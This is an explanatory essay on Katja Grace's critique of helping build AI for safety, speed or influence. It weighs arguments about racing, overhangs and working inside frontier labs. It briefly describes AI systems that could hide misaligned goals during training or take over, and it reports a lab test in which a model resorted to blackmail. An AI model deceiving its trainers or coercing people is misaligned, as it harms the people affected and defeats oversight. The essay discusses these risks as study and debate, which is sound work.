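# Katja Grace's critique of building AI for safety, speed and clout

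## What Grace argued, and whom she was answering

Katja Grace is a researcher and writer on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she asked why people who fear that AI could kill everyone so rarely try to slow its development. One short passage is about people who share that fear but help build AI anyway. Some of them think that fast progress now is safer than slow progress. Others hope to influence how the technology turns out by working at a frontier developer, or lab, which is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Grace thought both views might be right, but she was noticeably more doubtful about the second.

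Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that tries to answer questions that decisions about AI depend on, such as when machines will gain particular abilities, whether the change will be abrupt or gradual, and how likely it is to end in disaster. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she explained that most of the work goes into much easier questions that feed into those. One example was how fast cotton gins improved and whether Eli Whitney's was a sudden leap or one more step, which is evidence of how often technologies jump. She also surveys AI researchers, and she reports in the essay that the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10% and that about half of them were more pessimistic than she was.

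### The argument her readers shared

Grace was writing for people who mostly accepted some version of a basic argument for AI catastrophe. In the short version she gave on Hear This Idea, very capable AI will probably have goals, meaning that it tries to bring about particular things in the world. Those goals will probably be bad, and very smart agents working towards bad ends are likely to do enormous harm.

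There are reasons for each step. Goals make a system useful because it is easier to tell a machine what you want and let it work out how to get it than to operate a set of tools yourself. The goals might turn out bad because training aims at human values but misses slightly, and even a slight miss may mean losing nearly everything of value. Or a system might acquire a quite different goal, understand its situation, and hide that goal by behaving well during training. Alignment is the work of preventing this by getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

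In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the case with much more confidence. They write on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that housed Grace's project at the time of the podcast. They argue that nothing stops AI progress at the human level and that superintelligence, AI well beyond humans in every capacity, would very likely pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like current methods.

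Grace is less sure of the basic argument than many of her readers were. She thinks that having goals is a matter of degree, and that a business often wants a system that keeps to its role, much as it wants an employee who does not meddle in other departments. She is most hopeful about the goals themselves. Image generators learn from examples to draw convincing human faces, in detail that nobody could have written down, and she suspects that AI might learn human values in a similar way. Her doubts matter for reading the essay because her main objection to seeking influence inside a lab starts from the basic argument.

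### Alexander's fossil fuel community

Four months before the essay, Scott Alexander had addressed the same question on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in a post called *Why Not Slow AI Progress?: The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one community and went to the same parties, and that Greta Thunberg perhaps got bored of protesting and became a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies doing capabilities work, which is research and engineering that makes AI more able rather than safer.

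Safety advocates had also started the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander guessed that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather the talent in one place under careful leadership, so that nobody would need to hurry. OpenAI's founders spoke of the danger too, but by founding a rival they probably started the race that DeepMind was meant to avoid, in which each developer speeds up for fear that another will get there first. Then some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to set up Anthropic as a more careful alternative. It raised $580 million, most of it from people convinced by that pitch.

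Alexander understood why an outsider would find this odd. Many people in the field believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was delay. He still opposed a campaign to slow AI, for reasons that Grace summarizes as three.

His most important argument concerned the race to build advanced AI. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would work best on those that cared most about safety, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a thirty-year delay might transform alignment research and so change the answer.

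Coordination was the obvious way out of a race, but he thought it would be very hard. He could imagine the US regulating AI, perhaps with the big companies' support, but American rules would not bind China. When he raised this with people who work on AI policy, they asked whether a deal with China would be harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

His remaining reason was that a movement that set out to obstruct the AI companies could lose their cooperation and the goodwill of AI researchers. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and they might agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work. He thought the case for turning on the companies was "pretty slim".

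The interviewer Michael Trazzi presented part of a conversation with Grace as a rebuttal of Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, but Alexander responded that he was not sure she disagreed with him.

### The case for thinking about it

AI Impacts (2022) introduced Grace's essay as a reply to "18 or so reasons" for reflexively dismissing the idea of slowing AI. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should carry out any particular plan to slow AI, but she thought the first guess, before detailed analysis, should be a strong "probably". She also thought people should consider the question seriously before dismissing such a wide range of options.

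Grace felt most strongly about a double standard. By her account, the AI safety community had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and had found this very hard. Yet when asked whether they might instead try to stop people building dangerous AI, they replied that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. Alexander's policy contacts had found him holding much the same position.

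By slowing down AI, Grace means any of three things:

- slower progress across the board, as would follow if funding for AI fell;
- a shift of people and money from work that leads more directly to dangerous outcomes towards other projects;
- a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which could mean a permanent end to systems that are dangerous by nature.

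For Grace, a rule that requires proof of safety before a certain kind of model goes ahead counts as slowing AI down, even if nobody wanted delay for its own sake. She noted that her community already thought a lot about not actively speeding AI up, but she saw no serious attention to explicitly slowing it down now. The passage on speed and clout therefore differs slightly from the rest of the essay, because doing capabilities work for the sake of safety is an exception to the one kind of restraint her readers already favoured.

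Grace spends much of the essay arguing that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses caution or ethics have held back, among them nuclear energy, human cloning and a good deal of medicine. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills some 500,000 people a year. Progress can also stall when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Her examples show that restraint happens, though few involve anything like the money and state interest that AI attracts.

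On coordination, Grace points out that people all over the world avoid eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone gains by eating it. If powerful AI really would be a disaster for whoever built it, spreading good information might achieve much of what coordination would. She also objects to framing the issue in terms of friendship. She argues that safety advocates who push for caution may annoy AI researchers and suffer for it, but they are not betraying anyone, since most researchers do not want to destroy the world either and have no right to endanger it. And if a push from the safety community would look like treachery, plenty of people outside it also have a stake and could push for caution instead.

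Grace responds to the racing argument at greater length, using simple game-theoretic models in which going faster is often the wrong move even for the more careful side.

### "Safety from speed, clout from complicity"

In a passage of a few hundred words under this heading, Grace first grants that fast AI progress may be better for safety at present, and gives three arguments for this.

1. **Smoother progress.** If developers put each advance to use as soon as they can, progress probably comes in smaller steps. It is then harder for one party to shoot ahead of everyone and gain power. People also make better decisions because they have a truer picture of what AI can do, and are less likely to put their trust in a system that proves far more powerful than they expected.
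2. **Saving the delay for later.** Perhaps the main benefit of slowing down is time for safety research, that research works better with more advanced AI to study, and only so much slowing is available. A developer with a year's lead over its rivals, say, can afford to lose about a year in all. It might do better to spend that year just before the dangerous systems arrive than to spend it now.
3. **The same date by a different path.** Some underlying limit may govern progress, such as the money available for hardware, which might grow by a certain amount each year. Pushing ahead now would then use up room for growth and force slower progress afterwards. Powerful AI would arrive when it would have arrived anyway, but researchers would have spent more of the wait with systems advanced enough to learn from and not yet catastrophic.

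She adds in brackets that more things probably belong on the list.

Grace then lists two arguments for doing capabilities research oneself: it may prepare a researcher for later safety work, and a person who cares about safety may find good options in "the room where AI happens". She does not say there what those options are. Near the start of the essay, among opinions she has heard, she includes the same idea as the hope that safety-minded staff will push AI companies towards safer choices.

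All five seemed plausible to Grace, but also "plausibly wrong". She knew of no decisive analysis of any of them and did not offer one. Her impression was that "they could basically all go either way".

She is particularly sceptical only about the room, for two reasons. One starts from the basic argument for catastrophe. If superhuman agents will not have acceptable values, and will act on whatever values they do have until humanity is gone, then it hardly matters whether the people who switch them on are thoughtful or careless, "so long as they still turn the machines on". Because of that condition, the objection does not apply to an insider who could keep a dangerous machine off or make it less dangerous.

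Grace's other reason is that she suspects people commonly overrate the value of having someone who shares their values in a given job. She states this in one sentence and gives no evidence, and the suspicion does not depend on any view about AI.

Grace then concedes that the world is messier than these models, and writes, "I'd still pay a lot to be in the room to try." She doubted that being in the room was worth as much as its defenders believed, but she still thought it was worth a lot. People who cite the passage for its heading can easily miss this.

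The heading "clout from complicity" implies that people who gain a say over AI by helping with the thing they fear share in the wrong. Grace does not press that charge in the text below it. She comes closest in her pages on friendship with AI researchers, where she suggests that if anything here deserves condemnation as a betrayal, it is building machines that could plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others do.

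Grace names no company in the passage. She discusses one researcher deciding where to work, and does not discuss whether to found or fund a lab, which, unlike taking a job, can add a competitor to the race. That larger question comes from Alexander's history of the companies and from Grace's pages on racing. She cites the history when she remarks that many AI safety people have gone into capabilities work and even run the organisations. In the pages on racing, she asks whether the more careful side should try to win.

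### Reception and later views

Readers later reviewed the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates. One reviewer found its influence hard to measure but guessed that it was very large, because around the time it appeared, the reviewer and many others changed strategy and slowing AI became a much more common goal. Another, in a review of about one line, also thought it had been quite influential. It is hard to credit the essay alone, though, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay appeared, and Grace wrote that a number of other people had recently come to the same view.

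The more enthusiastic reviewer also had misgivings about the later campaigning, much of which drew on worries about jobs, copyright and disinformation. The reviewer thought these worries would count against many useful technologies. The reviewer also thought Grace had dealt with such concerns fairly well, and ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022.

Her tone has hardened since 2022. At the end of that year's essay, she tentatively favoured slowing AI in the near term but could go either way. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a post of 10 November, Grace (2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than taking care not to stop it too much. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of doing too little and, as in 2022, expects that badly aimed rules would mostly slow things down by accident. She also still thinks it unlikely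 that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She does not share the fear that involving the public is very dangerous. These views concern regulation and public opinion, so they don't settle whether she would still give up a lot to be in the room.

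## Would faster progress, or a careful developer in the lead, make AI safer?

Each of the three arguments for speed that Grace examines depends on several assumptions all being true, and one assumption in each looks much weaker than the others.

### Smoother progress

Smaller steps in AI progress improve safety only if unused gains would otherwise accumulate and cause a bigger jump later. The benefit of smoother progress must also outweigh the lost time, since building early may bring dangerous systems closer.

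Suppose AI gains ten points of ability a year on an invented scale, and becomes dangerous at 100. With yearly releases, people have to adjust to at most ten new points at a time, and a company that is a year behind is only ten points behind. If the companies release nothing for three years, people have to adjust to thirty new points at once when the first company releases.

The premise about time is the weak one. If the effort to use everything promptly also raises the pace to fifteen points a year, each yearly step is bigger and the danger arrives in under seven years instead of ten. It is also unclear whether seeing what AI can do makes people more careful. In Alexander's history of the AI companies, OpenAI's founders knew about the danger and responded by starting another lab.

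### Saving the delay for later

The case for using a limited amount of delay later rather than now depends both on research going better later and on a developer being able to save the delay it doesn't use now.

A developer with a twelve-month lead could pause to do safety research now or later. If a month of that research will be worth twice as much just before dangerous systems arrive as it is today, a year's pause would produce twelve units of research now or twenty-four later. But if rivals have cut the lead to five months by then, the later pause would produce only ten.

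The assumption that research goes better later has support from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thought that most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe. However, a leading developer that pauses to do this later work can do so only while it stays ahead. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he calls such a pause "burning a lead". The lead might not last long if everyone is racing, even if only to gain a lead they can burn later.

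The budget may not be fixed either. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace argues that public opinion and relations between countries can change in even a single year, so a campaign that wins one year of delay might go on to win more. She gives the example of February 2020, when people quickly changed their minds about the coronavirus. If she is right, some early delay would not reduce the amount available later.

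### The same date by a different path

The argument that pushing now uses up slack works only if developers cannot move the underlying limit by pushing.

Suppose powerful AI needs a $100 billion computer, and the money available for hardware grows by $10 billion a year. Powerful AI then arrives in year ten, whatever anyone does beforehand. Developers who always spend up to the limit have a $50 billion system to study in year five, while those who hold back until year nine have little to study before they make one enormous jump.

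But an impressive system in year five may well attract investors. If the money then grows by $20 billion a year, powerful AI arrives two and a half years early. This is the weak point in the argument. Since 2022, for example, demand for AI has driven up chip production and led companies to build or reopen nuclear power plants for their data centres.

If an underlying curve governs progress, a big leap should leave less room for further progress, which should then slow. Researchers at Grace's project roughly checked this against data on AI and other technologies, and found that large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. They had a small dataset, did no rigorous statistics and never published the work, so it is only weak evidence against the argument.

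### How much does an overhang matter?

The same reasoning is also an objection to slowing down. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of Grace's essay, worried that slowing AI would build up an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or know-how that allows a sudden jump in capability once someone uses it. Chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so a misaligned system that appeared later could take over more easily.

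Christiano reasoned similarly in 2023 about language-model agents, programs that give a language model a goal to work towards step by step. Companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, a little extra money could later produce a big jump. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day with very powerful systems was worth about two days now. On these figures the loss and the gain are equal, because the later half-day is worth one day now.

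Christiano was ambivalent about improving agents, and he strongly discouraged people from doing it for the sake of safety. He also thought agents were an unusually favourable case, because humans can follow the steps they take. For AI in general, he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He noted that the time regained averages zero across all forms of progress, since speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI forward by a day. Only speeding up a neglected part of the technology regains any time.

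The AI safety company Conjecture was more suspicious of the whole line of thought. Developers already have strong incentives to advance capabilities, so Conjecture argues in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that anyone who says alignment requires such advances should meet a higher standard of argument.

The size of the overhang is hard to estimate. By one estimate from April 2023, the final training run of a large language model cost about $40 million, when the biggest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. They could have afforded to spend far more, which suggests a large overhang. But a lab can't turn money into computing power immediately. Once it has bought the available chips, it has to wait for manufacturers to make more, and after that for new factories.

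Whether delay makes the overhang bigger depends on what gets delayed. A limit on training runs that leaves chipmakers alone would let hardware accumulate, while a general fall in AI funding would slow chipmakers too. One contributor to the debate around *AI pause will likely backfire* also expected that progress might return to its old trend only partially and gradually after a pause. If developers win back one year of a two-year pause, powerful AI still comes a year later, but progress just before it is faster, which leaves less time with nearly dangerous systems. That is a real drawback of slowing down, but showing that it outweighs the extra year would take a specific proposal and some numbers, and most people who bring up overhangs offer neither.

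### When does racing pay?

The hope for a careful developer in the lead rests on a different idea, that someone will build powerful AI anyway and it matters who does. Grace examines this idea with small two-player games in which each player either builds powerful AI or abstains.

She begins with an ordinary arms race, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A side gives up one unit to build, and a side that builds alone takes ten from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, both end up worse off than if neither had.

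Grace then adds doom, which costs both sides ten and can happen if anyone builds. When doom is certain, she calls the game a suicide race, and building is a mistake whatever the other side does. When the chance of doom is 50%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with yours first:

| | They build | They abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **You abstain** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

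Your best move is to copy the other side. If they build, you lose 6 by building and 10 by abstaining. If they abstain, you lose 1 by building and nothing by abstaining.

Grace doesn't say at what probability of doom, *p*, the best choice changes, but we can calculate it from her payoffs. If the other side abstains, building yields 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*, which beats the 0 from abstaining only if *p* is below 45%. If the other side builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and abstaining yields −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Building is therefore best below 45% and abstaining is best above 90%, whatever the other side does. In between, it is best to match the other side's choice.

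These numbers mean little in themselves because, as Grace says, she made up the payoffs. If the loss from doom is 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90% because a second builder adds no danger in her game.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post that credits Grace, generalises the lower threshold. If *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause once the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both put the risk at 10% or more. A commenter replied that winning might mean shaping the whole future of the universe, which could be as good as doom is bad. That would raise the threshold to 50%.

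Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. The hunters do best if they all go after the stag, but no one wants to be the only one who does. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. You have good reason to rush if the other country will, and probably good reason not to if it won't.

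That is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint takes a lot of trust. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, you do better to build if you think the other side is more than 20% likely to build. If the penalty for losing the race is 20 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 10%. Both thresholds are calculated from her payoffs. Grace accepts that holding back in hope may not make sense when you know the other side is racing by mistake. She would combine restraint with talking to them.

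### The spreadsheet

Friends of Grace's told her that these games left out the possibility that the other side has worse values or is more foolish, and might use AI to lock in its values for the long future. They argued that even if racing will probably kill everyone, the few worlds in which humanity survives matter so much that it is worth racing to be in charge of them.

Grace responded with a spreadsheet. Two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and some of each one's safety work also helps the other. She picked an example that she thought would sound like a clear case for racing:

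- Unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leading to a mediocre lock-in, worth only 5% as much as utopia.
- Your rival has a 5% chance of making any such lock-in actively bad, and a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if the AI is aligned. You would do neither.
- Your rival puts everything into capabilities. If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of getting there first. If you put everything into safety, you have none.
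- Half of your safety work carries over to your rival.

In this model, your best strategy is still to put everything into safety, because your work gets the rival halfway to full safety, and that is worth more than your lost chance of winning.

The arithmetic is easy to follow if we assume that halfway to full safety means an even chance of alignment, and that unaligned AI leads to utopia in 86% of cases. If you race, half the time you win with unaligned AI and half the time your rival does. If you work only on safety, your rival always wins, but half the time with aligned AI. Working only on safety therefore replaces your unaligned victory, worth about 0.86 of a utopia, with your rival's aligned victory, worth about 0.95.

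So the result depends on the rival being nearly as good as you. On the same assumptions, racing at full speed would beat full safety work if the rival had more than about a 13% chance of spoiling an aligned outcome. The result also depends on the rival using your research, which Grace's friends doubted would happen. She calls the models "flawed in many ways" and claims only that they are better than the intuitive models behind racing, and that it is far from obvious which way to go.

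### Who would actually slow down?

A common reply is that slowing AI would mostly slow the more careful developers. Alexander made this point about shaming companies, and Shah made it about regulation. If the public demanded limits on the computing power of companies trying to build human-level AI, the rules might bind companies with safety teams but miss those that dismiss the risk and say they are just making powerful tools. A rule that covered every large training run, whatever its owner called it, would avoid this. For this sort of reason, Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He thinks competition between countries is much harder to deal with.

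Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected to the payoffs in Grace's table. He thought most policymakers and AI experts found the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains from rapid progress. He also thought they were more enthusiastic about those gains than the table suggests, and that rivals feared each other more. Some people worry less about AI turning on humanity than about a permanent Chinese dictatorship if democracies give up the technology. There are also altruistic reasons for haste, since more than 60 million people die every year and aligned AI might prevent most of those deaths.

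Larger gains do change the incentives. If the sole builder takes 20 from the other side instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile until the chance of doom reaches about 63%. A government that thinks the chance is 2% will build regardless of what its rival does. Shulman concluded that credible demonstrations of the danger would matter a lot. I think he is right about how these people see the situation, but Grace's games are about what is actually in their interests.

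In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace illustrates that distinction by imagining cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn which from how hard the others are pulling. In a 2023 article for Time, she had argued that racing may suit researchers and investors who want fame and fortune even when it is bad for everyone else.

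Grace also argues that if nobody is close to solving alignment, it is futile for the more safety-minded team to win the race, because it won't know how to make the system safe, and racing may have left it less time to find out. This argument doesn't apply if care reduces the danger even somewhat, as in Carlsmith's example. But in that example, having the safer country win cuts the chance of extinction only from 60% to 50%, while mutual restraint cuts it to 10%.

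## Does being in the room give safety-minded people influence that matters?

Frontier participation means joining, funding or founding a frontier developer in order to make AI safer. It makes sense as a way to reduce risk if four things are true:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people help.
2. Safety-minded people inside a developer can change some of its decisions.
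3. Those changes make a catastrophe less likely.
4. The gain is bigger than the harm these people do by helping to build AI.

Grace's main objection is to the claim that insiders' decisions lower the risk. She argues that it hardly matters who turns on a system with bad values. She also suspects that people overrate having an ally in a job, and so doubts whether insiders change much at all.

### When care makes a difference

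The strength of the main objection depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is so easy that any developer would manage it, and a 40% chance that it is so hard that none would. In the remaining 20% of cases, a careful developer succeeds 75% of the time and a careless one 50%. Care then lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. These numbers are made up, but they show that the disagreement is about the size of the middle group. Someone who fully accepts the basic argument for catastrophe would make that group smaller. If it were 2% instead of 20%, care would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point.

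Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, takes the middle group seriously. In his 2023 piece *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he argues that aligning the first roughly human-level systems might be easy enough for a little extra work to make the crucial difference, though he thinks it might also be extremely hard.

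Even if alignment is too hard for anyone to solve, an insider could help by refusing to turn the system on, though how much this helps depends on the other developers. If a rival launches a similar system three months later, the refusal has delayed the danger by only three months. Carlsmith similarly argues that when a company drops out of the race, the companies that stay in still pose the danger, although the one that left can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results freely.

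Carlsmith had to consider a version of Grace's objection when Anthropic offered him a job helping to write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledges that most of the risk from misalignment may come from systems that disobey such a document. Writing "do not take over the world" is much easier than building a system that complies. He has some sympathy with this argument but took the job in November 2025. A system could do terrible harm while following badly chosen instructions, and he expects the document's content to affect how well a system obeys it. The content may also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

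### How much is one job worth?

If a researcher joins an AI developer and has a 10% chance of changing a decision in a way that lowers risk by five percentage points, she removes 0.5 points on average. But if her work also brings powerful AI forward by half a month, and each month lost adds one point of risk, she adds 0.5 points too, and her joining leaves the expected risk unchanged.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

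| Assumption | Risk removed | Risk added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The choice is worth 20 points | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The choice is worth 1 point | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Otherwise, someone with no interest in safety would do the same work | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Otherwise, someone with half her chance of deciding the choice would do the same work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
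| Otherwise, someone just as careful would do the same work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grace's main objection reduces the five points, and her suspicion about shared values reduces the 10%. The benefit is the product of the two figures, so halving both leaves a quarter of it.

People who work on capabilities often say that someone else would do the job if they didn't. If so, taking the job adds no harm, but it also adds no benefit if the other candidate is equally careful. This is a concern at a company like Anthropic, which attracts many people who worry about AI risk. Carlsmith accepts that his move there adds to the concentration of safety talent, though he thinks the particular work suits him unusually well. The other candidate might also go to a rival and speed up its work instead, so taking the job could still do some harm.

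People have a plausible reason to overestimate the 10%. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post from October 2025, suggests that some people want status and then persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. A commenter added two other motives, wanting to be important and wanting some control over the big forces at work. Someone with these motives would easily believe that being in the room matters. The estimate could still be right, so it's worth asking insiders which decisions they expect to change.

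The same calculation applies to a whole company, with bigger numbers on both sides. One critic of Karnofsky's post guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. If each month of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, Anthropic would have to reduce risk by three to five points to offset this. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product a few months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount, since research would have continued in the meantime. He had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022 and remained ambivalent, but thought the extra harm was much smaller once ChatGPT was out.

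### Would others build it anyway?

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the idea that AI developers all want to slow down and race only because the others do. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care. He expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He would expect only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the slowdown in itself but thinks the overall effect would be bad.

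Karnofsky gives the same answer to people who say that working at a lab makes you part of the problem. He accepts that it makes sense to judge an act, such as littering, by asking what would happen if everyone who thinks like you did the same. But he says this gives little reason to leave AI, because most of the people racing do not think like him and would not follow. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, and he told Wiblin that he is not neutral.

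It's hard to check how much rivals would slow down if the careful people left. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* complained that Dario Amodei helped cause the race that his company, Anthropic, now uses to justify itself, since he worked on OpenAI's early language models and then left to start a competitor. If that is right, "others will build it anyway" was less true when people like him were making their choices than it is today. The complaint would count against founding another lab more than against joining an existing one.

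Some people reject the premise. One reply to the fossil fuel post on Astral Codex Ten called for an AI equivalent of the environmentalists who work on alternative energy, people who would pursue abundant energy or longer lives directly instead of building a general AI and asking it to provide them. This gives worried researchers something else to do, but it wouldn't stop a company that wants general AI for the money.

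### What a careful company could do

Carl Shulman, in his comments on Grace's essay, described why a relatively safety-minded company might think it should push ahead. By advancing AI now, it can have far more money, expertise and research standing when those things matter most. OpenAI was then reportedly worth over $20 billion, and presumably had more influence over AI and could do more alignment work than if it had not pushed ahead. People who stay out of AI development may have little influence at the decisive time.

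OpenAI had made much the same argument in its charter, which said that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". To prevent a reckless race at the end, the charter also promises that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

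Karnofsky's "successful, careful AI lab" is a more detailed version of the idea. He imagines a developer that is at least moderately competitive and much more concerned about alignment than its peers. It could:

- make money and spend it on alignment research;
- work out good practices in security and governance, which other companies would find easier to copy than to invent;
- give people who care about alignment the experience and credibility to be influential elsewhere later.

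He thinks such a company need not speed AI up much if it never releases anything more advanced than what others have already released. With a lead of several months, it could also use early human-level systems to work on alignment.

By 2025, he was putting more weight on cheap improvements. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists three things a frontier company can do: develop practical safety measures that others might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. His model is an Open Philanthropy-funded campaign that got food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, while changing the law would have been much harder. He accepts that this approach makes things better without making them good, and thinks getting the risk really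 low would need government policy.

Gathering evidence avoids much of Grace's objection, because the evidence may persuade other people not to turn the machine on. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail. The team member said the purpose was to produce a result vivid enough to make the risk of misalignment real to policymakers who had never thought about it. Outsiders can run such tests too, but a developer sees its strongest models first and knows more about how people use them.

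Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI when Grace's essay appeared, made a different argument in a comment on it. He thought that companies could be much more careful without cancelling launches, and that the main obstacle was a lack of good ideas and people to carry them out, not unwillingness to trade speed for safety. If he was right, a capable safety researcher could help a lot without winning an argument with management. But Brundage said that this could change, and his argument seems least likely to hold when the only safe option left is to stop.

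The critic who blamed Anthropic for accelerating AI also argued that a careful lab needs investors and talented staff, and that it is hard to attract either while saying loudly that everyone should slow down, so the lab would end up opposing any rule that slowed it substantially. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since a rule that covers every company needn't hurt any one of them, and big companies in other industries have supported rules that slow things down.

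However, Karnofsky has a similar worry about the leaders of such a lab. They can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now to do good later, and he knows of no failsafe way to tell whether they mean it. Shulman thought that even at the companies that put more effort into safety, the most powerful staff were very keen to race, at least until they were close to catastrophe or governments coordinated a slowdown. He expected it would be much easier to get these companies to fund research into the dangers than to get them to stop.

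One reader asked Carlsmith whether investors would simply replace Amodei if Anthropic dropped out of the race. Another replied that, as of November 2024, a trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not fire Amodei by themselves. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. Carlsmith is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

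Amodei doesn't think good intentions at one company are enough either. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood quotes, he writes that the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that the only solution is legislation. If he is right, one of the most important tests of a careful lab is whether it supports laws that would slow it down.

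The computer scientist David Bau admires Anthropic and praised it for holding back a powerful model in April 2026. But in *Dario's weird race to the top* (2026), he finds it a little odd, and even convenient, that the company justifies building dangerous technology by saying that someone less careful would otherwise build it.

### Learning from capabilities work

Another defence, which doesn't depend on influencing the employer, is that capabilities work trains people for safety research. Someone could spend two years learning to train large models, change no decisions, and still be much better at alignment afterwards. The skills overlap because much of the work of turning a raw model into a product is getting it to do what people want when that is hard to specify.

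But the benefit comes only if the person later moves into safety, and a good salary and interesting work are reasons to stay in capabilities. Someone who can get a safety job at a lab can learn much of the same material there without spending years on capabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains why he opposes working at AI companies except in some safety roles.

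### Is it "defection" to urge caution?

Influence inside a lab depends on access, and people who push for caution may lose that access. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected an attempt to slow AI through regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as enemies or Luddites. Others described such an attempt as "defecting" against friends who work on capabilities.

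Grace denies that this would be a betrayal and objects to calling it "defection". If the worry is that AI researchers will react badly, she thinks the accurate description is "we might get punished". "Defection" implies that the safety side would be breaking a fair bargain, but in the bargain she describes, safety people keep quiet about what they want while capabilities researchers build dangerous AI. She thinks the word may also cause some of the resentment it warns about, just as your partner might reasonably feel hurt if you described every evening with friends as cheating. She grants that the case would be more complicated if the researchers were confident that their work was safe, but her survey suggests that many are not.

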